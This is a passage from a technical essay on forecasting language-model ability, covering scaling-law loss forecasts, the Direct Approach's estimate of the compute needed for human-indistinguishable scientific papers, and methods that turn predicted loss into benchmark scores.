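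Li and Liu fixed their own forecast for this run when it was 3.84 percent complete. They recorded it in a version-control system with a timestamp, but settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived. Their method combined the four smaller models with five early measurements from the large run. Its average error over the next 14 checkpoints was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's law. Without the early measurements, its error was 0.079, so the improvement came from those measurements. A developer can use such measurements to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it.

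Early loss measurements from a run do not always improve the forecast for the rest of it. On the seven larger Delphi runs, adding the first 20 percent of the loss curve reduced the average error over the rest of the curve by 56 percent, but it improved the forecast for only four of the seven.

A pre-registered range can also be too wide to test much. All 14 checkpoints fell within Li and Liu's 90 percent intervals, but checkpoints from one run are closely related, so they do not count as 14 separate successes. For the final loss, the interval ran from 1.850 to 2.455 nats. The model had already reached 2.2525 after 14.6 percent of training, so the final loss could have fallen within the interval without any further improvement.

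### Longer distances and new methods

The forecasts with published percentage errors extrapolate a few hundredfold at most. They give good reason to expect an error of around 1 percent when a developer keeps the training recipe fixed and carefully trains a series of smaller models. The GPT-4 forecast suggests that extrapolating a thousandfold or more can also work, but it is weak evidence because it is a single result with no published percentage error.

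Developers have relied on longer extrapolations anyway. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25, which is 3,800 times the largest of those budgets. The extrapolation recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to the model that Meta trained. Checking this forecast of the best model size would require training models of other sizes with the same budget. The finished model's good performance is weak evidence that the forecast was right, because the loss changes little near the optimum.

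A forecast for 10^28 FLOP based on Delphi's small runs would extrapolate compute by a factor of about 33 million. A laboratory could reduce that factor by fitting the law to much larger models. With runs the size of Llama 3 405B, it would be about 260. But the reducible loss at 10^28 FLOP would be far smaller than in any of these tests, so an error in E that mattered little at 10^23 FLOP could ruin the forecast.

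A scaling law can also mispredict a larger model's loss because the training method has changed. Hall reports that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model was theoretically 6.7 times as efficient as the earlier Delphi recipe, although the gain on Marin's actual hardware was 3.6-fold. At 10^23 FLOP on the refitted Chinchilla frontier, 6.7 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, or 3 percent. Even a perfectly fitted law for the Delphi recipe would therefore have overestimated the new model's loss by about that much, which is 15 times the error of the Delphi forecast.

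Marin could forecast the new model because it already knew the recipe. Someone forecasting a model several years away doesn't know which architecture, data or optimiser its developers will use, and none of these tests measures the resulting error. The tests also stop at the end of pretraining. *Hinted Scaling Laws* finds that bits per byte follows compute much less cleanly in post-trained model families than in Delphi.

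## From predicted loss to text indistinguishable from human work

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to infer capabilities from loss, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They ask how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read before recognising that a machine wrote it. They then use the scaling law to calculate the training compute at which the expert would have to read as much text as, for example, a whole scientific paper. They argue that a model whose papers pass as a scientist's would be at least as competent as the scientists it imitates.

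### Why indistinguishable work implies competence

Suppose an expert cannot tell a model's mathematics papers from those of professional mathematicians. If the model were a worse mathematician, its papers would contain faults that the expert could use to pick them out. Barnett and Besiroglu sum this up as the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence.

A program can be very good at Go and still be easy to tell from a human player, because no person plays the way it does. Passing a test of indistinguishability from humans shows competence but isn't necessary for it, so the compute needed to pass is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

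Barnett and Besiroglu measure a model by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish its work from an expert's. A sample is a token in text, and could be a single move in chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program is practically indistinguishable in a single game, since most games end much sooner.

### How many tokens a judge needs

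The calculation assumes an ideal judge who knows the probability P that a human author would write each possible next token and the probability Q that the model would. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. Each token adds ln(P/Q) to the logarithm of the odds that a human is the author. A token with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.2 adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When a human wrote the text, the average addition per token is Σ P ln(P/Q), which is the KL divergence. The Direct Approach uses the reducible loss, L − E, as the value of this divergence.

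The judge stops on reaching 90 percent confidence either way, when the log odds are ln 9 or −ln 9. A judge who is 90 percent confident should be right nine times out of ten, so the average log odds at the stopping point, counted towards the right answer, are

0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 = 1.758

Each token adds the KL divergence to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so the expected number of tokens is 1.758 divided by the KL divergence. This method is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s.

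Wald's formula assumes independent samples, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which means that its statistics never change and that one long enough sample reveals all of them. The average evidence per token then approaches a constant in a long text, and the same formula applies. They acknowledge that real language doesn't fit this assumption, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back.

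With the original constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.228 nats, so an ideal judge would recognise its writing after about eight tokens. No human reader is that quick. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, S. They show that a reader who takes in only a fraction 1/S of the evidence would on average need the same number of tokens. For a human judge, the number of tokens k is

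k = 1.758·S / KL divergence

With a slowdown of 50, an expert would recognise Chinchilla's writing after about 390 tokens, or just under 300 words.

### The compute needed for a scientific paper

Epoch AI's interactive model is about transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI considers scientific research a strong candidate for a task that would have this effect, so it based the target length on a typical paper. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages. At 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, that makes 5,600 tokens. For a slowdown of 50 and 90 percent confidence, the KL divergence has to fall to

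1.758 × 50 / 5,600 = 0.0157 nats per token

An ideal judge would still distinguish such a model's text from human writing after 112 tokens. But the model only has to write well enough that a human expert can't tell the difference over the length of the paper.

To turn this into compute, set the reducible loss on the compute-optimal frontier equal to 0.0157 and solve for C:

original constants: C = 10^21 × (0.6020 / 0.0157)^(1/0.1548) ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP

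Besiroglu constants: C = 10^21 × (0.4883 / 0.0157)^(1/0.1783) ≈ 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP

The two sets of constants come from largely the same training runs, but the compute they imply differs 70-fold. Under the original constants, the best model would have about 100 trillion parameters and train on 27,000 trillion tokens. Under the Besiroglu constants, it would have 54 trillion parameters and train on about 720 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the number Meta planned for its largest Llama 3 model. Reaching these figures requires extrapolating by a factor of tens of millions under the Besiroglu constants and billions under the original ones, while the successful loss forecasts with published errors extrapolated a few hundredfold at most.

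The report by Barnett and Besiroglu mistakenly omits the exponent 1/(α+β) from G in the frontier formula, giving it as αA/βB. The error has little effect because the loss changes so little near the best model size. It would raise the compute requirement by 0.3 percent with the original constants and by 14 percent with the corrected ones. Rounding the exponents has a larger effect. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a detailed explanation of the method, lists both sets of exponents to two decimal places. These rounded values give requirements of 3.0 × 10^31 and 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, which widens the gap between the two from 70-fold to about 230-fold.

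The requirement is so sensitive because it depends on a high power of the target:

C ∝ (k/S)^(1/γ)

The compute required grows as the length of the text to the power 1/γ, which is about 6.5 for the original constants and 5.6 for the corrected ones. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the compute by 88 or 49, respectively. Convergence Analysis suggests that an AI might have to be convincing over a larger body of work than one paper. Requiring ten papers' worth of text would multiply the compute by 2.9 million or 410,000. Ten times the compute makes the text only 43 or 51 percent longer.

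Barnett and Besiroglu consider the right length even more uncertain than the scaling law. They averaged estimates from Epoch's staff and got 3,129 tokens at the 15th percentile and 141,714 at the 85th. The slowdown factor also came from a poll of staff. Its median in the interactive model is 53.1, with 9.84 at the 15th percentile and 290 at the 85th. The table shows how much the slowdown matters for a paper of 5,600 tokens.

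| Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Required KL divergence (nats per token) | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, Besiroglu constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | 0.0003 | 1.6 × 10^42 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 560 | 0.0031 | 5.5 × 10^35 | 2.0 × 10^33 |
| 50 | 112 | 0.0157 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| 290 | 19 | 0.0910 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The lowest figure is less than the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Barnett and Besiroglu had the same problem in 2023. Their distribution put some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they adjusted it to account for the fact that transformative AI had not arrived.

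### Why E cancels but still matters

E doesn't appear in the formula for the required compute, because the method uses only the reducible loss. But researchers estimate E together with the other four constants, so if their estimate of E is too high, their estimate of γ will be too large, and the reducible loss will seem to shrink faster as compute grows than it does.

The table applies the 0.0157-nat target to the three laws that agree at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, from the earlier comparison of near-optimal fits.

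| E | γ | Reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.163 | 0.556 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 1.82 | 0.178 | 0.488 | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| 1.88 | 0.196 | 0.426 | 2.1 × 10^28 |

The three laws predict nearly the same loss within the range of the training runs, but their estimates of the required compute differ 150-fold. The values of E in the table range from about two standard errors below the Besiroglu estimate to about two above it, so none of them is implausible.

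The Besiroglu constants require about 1,300 times more compute than the original ones to reach a total loss of 1.845 nats, but 70 times less to reach a KL divergence of 0.0157. The total loss is harder to reach because the corrected law has a higher floor, while imitation is easier because less of the loss is attributed to the model's own errors. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a copy of Epoch's Python notebook, the median requirement fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

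Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed a draft, worried about how many free constants the law has. His *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* calls E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by estimating the others. He was still content with a forecast conditional on the law continuing to hold.

Epoch AI's interactive model represents uncertainty in the constants by giving A, B, α and β separate normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. This is questionable because errors in B and β compensate for each other in a real fit. If β rises from 0.28 to 0.33 while B stays at 411, the data term for a run on 10 billion tokens falls from 0.65 to 0.21 nats, a change far larger than the fitted law's errors. If the model draws the constants independently, as its description suggests, many of its simulated laws fit the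 training runs poorly. Refitting the law to resampled data would avoid this.

A more basic objection is that E may not be the entropy of the text, in which case L − E is not the KL divergence. Even a small gap between E and the entropy would matter, because the target is only about half the standard error of E in the Besiroglu fit and less than 1 percent of E. If a family of models can get no closer than 0.016 nats to the true entropy, for example because its context window is too short, then no amount of compute will take it to the target, and the calculated figure isn't an upper bound for that family.

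Barnett and Besiroglu accept that both the formula and its constants are uncertain, and that the Chinchilla law strictly applies only to the models and data used to fit it. Scientific papers could well be harder to imitate than web pages. In a later essay for Epoch AI, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett replies that the exponents of scaling laws appear very similar across different kinds of data, even though the coefficients differ. He suggests correcting for harder text by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the compute. With the original constants, this amounts to assuming that papers have about twice the reducible loss of web text at the same compute budget. Barnett thought that, with this correction, fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough using 2022 algorithms. His reply deals reasonably well with a wrong coefficient, but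 it doesn't help if the models' loss approaches a floor above the true entropy.

### Rare errors and the slowdown factor

A low average loss can also hide a few errors that ruin the work. The target of 0.0157 nats per token allows a total of 88 nats over 5,600 tokens. Suppose that one human paper in a hundred contains a fatal mistake, compared with half of the model's papers, and that the papers are otherwise alike. The mistakes then contribute only

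0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.64 nats

to the divergence over a whole paper. The model could meet the target comfortably while getting half of its papers badly wrong.

An expert who noticed a fatal mistake would have odds of 50 to 1 that the language model wrote the paper, far more than the 9 to 1 needed for 90 percent confidence. With S = 50, the slowdown model shrinks those odds to 1.08 to 1, because it discounts a glaring error as heavily as a slightly odd word choice. Human readers probably miss nearly all of the slight oddities, which suggests a large slowdown, but a good expert may give a serious error almost its full weight. If so, a language model could reach the calculated loss and still fail the test, and the supposed upper bound on the requirement would be too low.

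Even a careful expert who sees only the text cannot check whether the experiments took place, and a fabricated result can read exactly like a real one. Indistinguishability is strongest as evidence of competence when the judge can check everything that matters, as in a mathematical proof. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with tools and unlimited time, but a judge who uses them well would have a smaller slowdown, and the first rows of the table on slowdown factors show how quickly a smaller slowdown raises the requirement.

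Sempere had several doubts about the judge. He pointed out that people who know they update too slowly could correct for it. He also suspected that human judges sometimes take evidence for a machine as evidence for a person. Such judges could become confident too early, and in the wrong answer, rather than simply needing more text.

Sempere also noticed that the formula assumes a judge's final confidence is close to the threshold. This assumption fails if a model's writing is nearly perfect but occasionally contains an unmistakable sign of its origin, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. He did not expect this to cause much error, and a simple example supports him. Suppose that one token in a thousand is something no person would ever write, and that the model is otherwise perfect. The KL divergence is then 0.001 nats per token, and the formula gives about 1,760 tokens.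 An ideal judge reading the model's text would need about 890 on average, because a single such token shows that a model wrote it. The formula is therefore off by a factor of two in tokens. The error in compute is larger, because doubling the number of tokens a judge needs takes 49 to 88 times the compute.

The example also shows a limit of loss as a measure. Loss is averaged over human text, so it measures how well the model predicts what people write, whereas a judge of the model's own writing looks at how much of it people would not have written. These two quantities are similar when the model is slightly wrong everywhere but can differ a lot when its errors are rare and glaring.

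Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from generated text. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 percent sure whether a human or a model wrote it. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for being correct about as often as they claim, and would improve with practice. The slowdown would be the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different kinds of text would test whether the slowdown is constant.

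This experiment would be useful, but its result would not apply directly to a stronger model. Today's judges can rely on faults that a better model might not have, so the slowdown could rise as models improve. Calculating how fast an ideal judge would be also requires an estimate of the KL divergence, and that estimate depends on E.

### Competence without imitation

The requirement is an upper bound because developers may find a way to produce a competent researcher that takes less compute than training a model to imitate one. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and thought in 2023 that it was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep-learning models that write one token at a time remained dominant. To get a better estimate, it multiplied the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale by 5/7, a factor based on judgment rather than the scaling law.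 This would lower 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP to 2.8 × 10^29, and 2.4 × 10^29 to 1.3 × 10^28.

A commenter on the forum version of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that the correction should be much larger. Training powerful AI mainly by imitating humans seemed very inefficient to the commenter, who expected developers to switch to something better and considered about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute a reasonable central estimate for transformative AI. Barnett replied that the Direct Approach was not his overall view. He adjusted its estimate downwards because it gives a bound, and centred his own on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

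The commenter was right about the direction, because the Direct Approach leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or working code whether or not a person would have written them. The table shows how much the approach misses for OpenAI's models. It comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on using loss to pace AI development. The table's last column is an index of general capability.

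| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so it should imitate human text best before further training, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A model can therefore become much more capable without getting closer to the distribution of human text. Its final version may even be easier to recognise as machine-written, because reinforcement learning changes how it writes.

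### The bound and the models since 2023

Models trained with far less compute than these figures have since shown strong research abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements that backslashN (2026) discusses in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statements leave room for the most powerful models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more.

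The compute requirement is about 2,400 times a budget of 10^26 FLOP under the Besiroglu constants and 170,000 times under the original constants. Even if the models doing the research used ten times that budget, they would still be far below both requirements.

Better algorithms explain part of the gap, because the requirement assumes 2022 methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Over four years the reduction is about 1,300-fold, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2022. That is slightly below the Besiroglu figure and about 130 times below the original one.

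The conversion probably makes the method look better than it is. The sixfold estimate is for benchmark performance, to which reinforcement learning contributes, while the Direct Approach requires an estimate of how much the compute needed to imitate human text has fallen. The close match with the Besiroglu figure also depends on a slowdown of 50. With a slowdown of 10, the same constants give a requirement of 2.0 × 10^33 FLOP, about 15,000 times the converted budget.

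None of this refutes the bound. If the method shows that some amount of compute is sufficient, a competent model that used less is consistent with it. Automating part of AI development also doesn't prove that a model can replace human scientists in general, which is closer to what the paper-writing test is meant to establish. Sempere had recommended stating more prominently that the result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and that advice looks sensible in hindsight.

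The evidence counts against using the figure as an estimate of when research ability will appear. Anyone who in 2023 expected no strong AI research before 10^31 FLOP, or planned to regulate only training runs near that size, would have been far too late. The evidence also weakens Epoch AI's claim that the bound was probably within a few orders of magnitude of the real requirement. Even without correcting for better algorithms, the original figure is more than five orders of magnitude above 10^26 FLOP, although models trained at 10^26 FLOP may not yet meet the full standard.

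To refute the bound, researchers would need a model that reached the required KL divergence but could not do the work. No developer has trained a model at 10^29 FLOP, so nobody can run that test for scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest trying the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. Researchers could calculate the compute needed for play that experts cannot distinguish from a person's, then compare it with the compute that AI systems historically needed to master each game. Those tests would show how loose the bound usually is. They would be less informative about rare fatal errors in a long argument, because it is much easier to detect a bad move from a lost game than a false step from a finished paper.

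## From predicted loss to benchmark scores

The Direct Approach turns a predicted loss into a claim about imitation. Developers more often want a number they can check later, such as the share of questions a future model will answer correctly on a particular test. To get one, forecasters usually predict the loss, then convert it into a score with a second curve.

### The two-step method

The first step is the scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. For the second, forecasters measure the loss and the benchmark score of many existing models and fit an S-shaped curve, usually a logistic function:

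S = g + (h − g) / (1 + exp(s(L − L_m)))

Here S is the score, g is the score from guessing and h is the highest score a model can reach. L_m is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and h, and s sets how sharply the score rises as the loss falls. The loss can be measured on general text or on the benchmark's correct answers.

Differentiating shows how an error in the loss carries over to the score:

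dS/dL = −s(S − g)(h − S) / (h − g)

An error of ΔL in the predicted loss has almost no effect on the score when the score is near g or h. The effect is largest halfway between them, where the score changes by about s(h − g)/4 × ΔL.

The table shows what happens if the true loss is 1 percent higher than predicted. It uses an invented test with four answer choices, so g = 0.25 and h = 1, and sets s = 20. The midpoint is 2.032 nats, the loss that the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts for a compute-optimal model at 10^23 FLOP.

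| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if the loss is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 32.6% | 30.1% |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| 10^24 | 1.960 | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 93.8% | 91.2% |

An error of 1 percent is good for a loss forecast, but at 10^23 FLOP it moves the score by 7.5 points.

The first row has a different problem. Models at 10^21 FLOP and below all score about 25 percent, so their scores give almost no information about where the curve will start to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gives an extreme example from AIME, a mathematics competition. An S-curve in model size, based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted a score close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12 percent.

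### Average scores and single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used the two-step method on the 104 models with which they had also tested loss forecasts. They predicted the error rate, averaged over 17 benchmarks, from the loss:

error rate = u − v·exp(−wL)

This formula describes the lower half of an S-curve, where scores rise faster and faster as the loss falls. It does not level off near a perfect score, so it suits weak models better than strong ones.

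Models trained with a twentieth of the compute were enough to predict the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05 percent of its value. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the prediction was off by 3.6 percent. Scores on single benchmarks were much harder to predict. On the four benchmarks listed separately, the prediction's relative error for the larger model ranged from 2 to 82 percent, depending on the benchmark and the training text. The average was probably easier to predict because overestimates on some benchmarks cancelled underestimates on others.

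The 0.05 percent figure is also fragile. When Gadre and colleagues dropped a single 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, the error rose to 10.64 percent. That model accounted for most of the fit's compute, which was about ten times what the fit for loss alone required. They had also chosen the 17 benchmarks because a 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance on them. A forecaster cannot choose benchmarks this way when studying an ability that small models lack.

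Epoch AI's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance* found a similar pattern in an earlier backtest, which used results from older or smaller models to forecast results that were already known. Forecasts based on compute were moderately accurate for aggregate scores and less accurate for single tasks, though still more accurate than using each task's average score as the forecast.

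*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* measured the error from the second step alone by giving logistic curves each model's true loss instead of a predicted one. Over 66 tasks, the predicted accuracy was still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score in the training data. On model families not used to fit the curves, errors were about four times as large as on new runs of models that were used.

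The same paper trained a neural network to make the predictions instead, with an average error of 1.99 points. The network used the probability of each token in a validation text, not just the average loss, along with the model's scores over the first 20 percent of training. The network is therefore useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but a forecaster has no such scores before the run starts.

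### Llama 3 and Delphi

In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark performance in two steps. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta related training compute to the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. This loss is closer to the benchmark than the loss on web text, so the S-curve has fewer differences to account for. An equivalent loss is harder to find for tasks such as writing a working program, where many different answers are correct.

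Marin's forecasts for Delphi included both kinds of task. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description Marin published with one of the models, explains the procedure for MMLU, HumanEval (a coding test) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Marin first predicted the probability of the correct choice for MMLU and the loss in bits per byte for the other two. Below about 10^21 FLOP, scores stay near chance even as these measures improve. Marin therefore fitted the S-curve to an outside pool of models, some of which were good enough to show where the curve rises.

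*Hinted Scaling Laws* repeated this procedure on GSM8K, where the largest Delphi model solves about a quarter of the problems. When both fits used only the smaller Delphi models, the forecast was a nearly flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Adding 11 outside models produced a good S-curve, but errors in the predicted bits per byte could still make the forecast inaccurate, because the largest model is near the steepest part of the curve. Marin's accurate loss forecast therefore did not reliably lead to an accurate forecast of the GSM8K score.

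The outside pool has to contain models better than the one being forecast, but no such models exist when a developer is training the most capable model in the world. Outside models are also trained on different data, so their S-curve may not apply to the developer's model.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

A forecaster can also skip the loss. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law with only two constants to each benchmark:

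−ln S = A/C^α

S is again the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The law produces an S-shaped curve without a logistic function. If α is 0.25 and a model scores 30 percent, ten times the compute raises the score to 51 percent and a hundred times raises it to 68 percent. The law has no term like E because a perfect score is possible in principle, although mislabelled questions lower the highest achievable score on some benchmarks.

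The direct law was tested on 12 benchmarks using models with up to 17 billion parameters, all trained at 20 tokens per parameter. It was fitted to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used to predict the scores of larger runs. The error averaged 2.0 points across the benchmarks, from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with a logistic curve.

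Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding, because the second curve amplifies errors from the first. Having fewer constants may also help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a direct broken power law with six constants was off by only 2.0 points.

For runs at different ratios of tokens to parameters, they adapted the Chinchilla formula:

−ln S = A/N^α + B/D^β

The predicted benchmark scores were off by 1.8 points on average on held-out runs. The formula used to predict them has the same two terms as the loss law, A/N^α and B/D^β, so fitting it to runs with a single ratio of D to N would leave A and B just as hard to separate.

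The direct law's advantage comes from short extrapolations. The largest held-out run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method can't be used on a benchmark until some runs reach that threshold. Their training mixture was 10 percent mathematical reasoning data, which probably made GSM8K scores start rising earlier. On Delphi, a direct S-curve in compute underpredicted the largest model's GSM8K score by 12 points, even with runs of up to 10^22 FLOP in the fit.

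Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how the distance affects such forecasts. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Their law is

−ln(pass@k) = E_k + K_k/C^(α_k)

with separate constants for each k. They fitted it to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the result for the largest model, and then raised the limit step by step. On GSM8K, with k = 1 or 100, forecasts became useful only when the largest fitted checkpoint was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With k = 10,000 it had to be within a factor of about 30.

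Even then, the error was around 10 percent of −ln(pass@k). If the true pass rate is 50 percent, the forecast could be between about 47 and 54 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, the forecast could be between 1.4 and 3.0 percent. That error is small in percentage points but large for someone who wants to know when a rare ability will become common.

Interpreting the constant E_k requires as much caution as interpreting E in the loss law. For a single attempt, the fit in compute gives a value of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above exp(−2), or 14 percent. A version with separate terms for N and D gives 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2 percent. The largest Delphi model already exceeds both ceilings. It was trained on different data, but its result still shows that a fitted ceiling is weak evidence about what later models can do.

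Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to a worked solution. This law's fitted constants were stable even when the models used to fit it had about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. Despite this stability, its forecasts were only about as accurate as those from the other two laws. A forecaster would also need to predict the probability of the worked solution for a model that does not exist yet.

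### Getting a signal from models that score zero

*Hinted Scaling Laws* offers a way around the flat part of the curve, which is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. The researchers showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words masked, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fitted one curve to compute and the amount of help, H, together:

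S = max(F, g + (h − g)·σ(b₁ log₁₀ C + b₂H + b₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

F is the score of models that have not yet begun to improve. More help moves a model along the curve much as more compute would. Without help, Delphi models stay near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP, but with half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7 percent. Setting H, the amount of help, to zero in the fitted curve gives a forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

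This method predicted the score at 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points, using Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and hints from a stronger model. An S-curve fitted directly to the same Delphi models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is the best evidence so far that a benchmark forecast can work over a thousandfold extrapolation, but it comes from tests on models that already existed, and Delphi is the only family among them designed for studying scaling. The forecasts are also sensitive to noise. Their average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with extra training runs from different random seeds, compared with 10.2 points with the original seeds alone.

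The help also has to reveal differences in ability. Giving models the final answer on a random half of the questions would raise every zero-scoring model to 50 percent, so the forecaster couldn't tell which were more capable. The method therefore needs good worked solutions, which are harder to find for tasks near the limits of what people can do.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

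Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, argue that successes like these are the exception. They re-examined all 46 benchmarks from the experiments by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

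The text used to measure the loss could even reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama corpus appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to improve sooner. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

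The 39 percent figure depends on a strict definition. A benchmark counts as predictable only if its scores are close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a sudden S-shaped rise counts as a failure. A logistic curve could fit some of those rises afterwards, but predicting them from models on the flat part of the curve would still be hard. Many of the models were also too weak for the harder tasks. Lourie and colleagues say their result concerns current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

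Krajewski and colleagues give the most direct reply, since they found smooth curves on all 12 of their benchmarks. They trained every model with one recipe and studied popular benchmarks that their models could learn, so other recipes or benchmarks could still show irregular behaviour. They also accept that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

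A second reply is that loss does track capability when the pretraining data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that this held even across changes in architecture and tokeniser. This finding supports using loss as the intermediate step within one model family. But it doesn't make the irregular benchmarks predictable, because a consistent relationship can still have a shape that nobody can extrapolate.

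A forecast of the average score across many benchmarks deserves some trust when the data and recipe stay fixed, the small models already score above chance, and the target model uses at most about a hundred times their compute. A forecast for a single benchmark needs to be backtested on that benchmark before it is trusted. Hints may allow forecasts for models with even more compute, but so far only one research team has shown this.

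### Why models with the same loss differ in ability

Training on more mathematics and less fiction could leave the average loss unchanged while reducing errors on equations and increasing them on dialogue. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions rose smoothly with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Loss is therefore a poor guide to benchmark scores when the models come from different developers. Patel ranked a mixed pool of models on reasoning benchmarks that the ranking method had not seen. Cross-entropy loss gave a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. A measure that gave different weights to different tokens of an expert's solution reached 0.81.

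Training after pretraining also gives models with equal loss different benchmark scores, as it did with GPT-4o and o1. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied this effect across thousands of open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of post-trained models fall below, which they treated as the best that current methods can reliably attain. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fits these scores well.

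To see whether the boundary lasts, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

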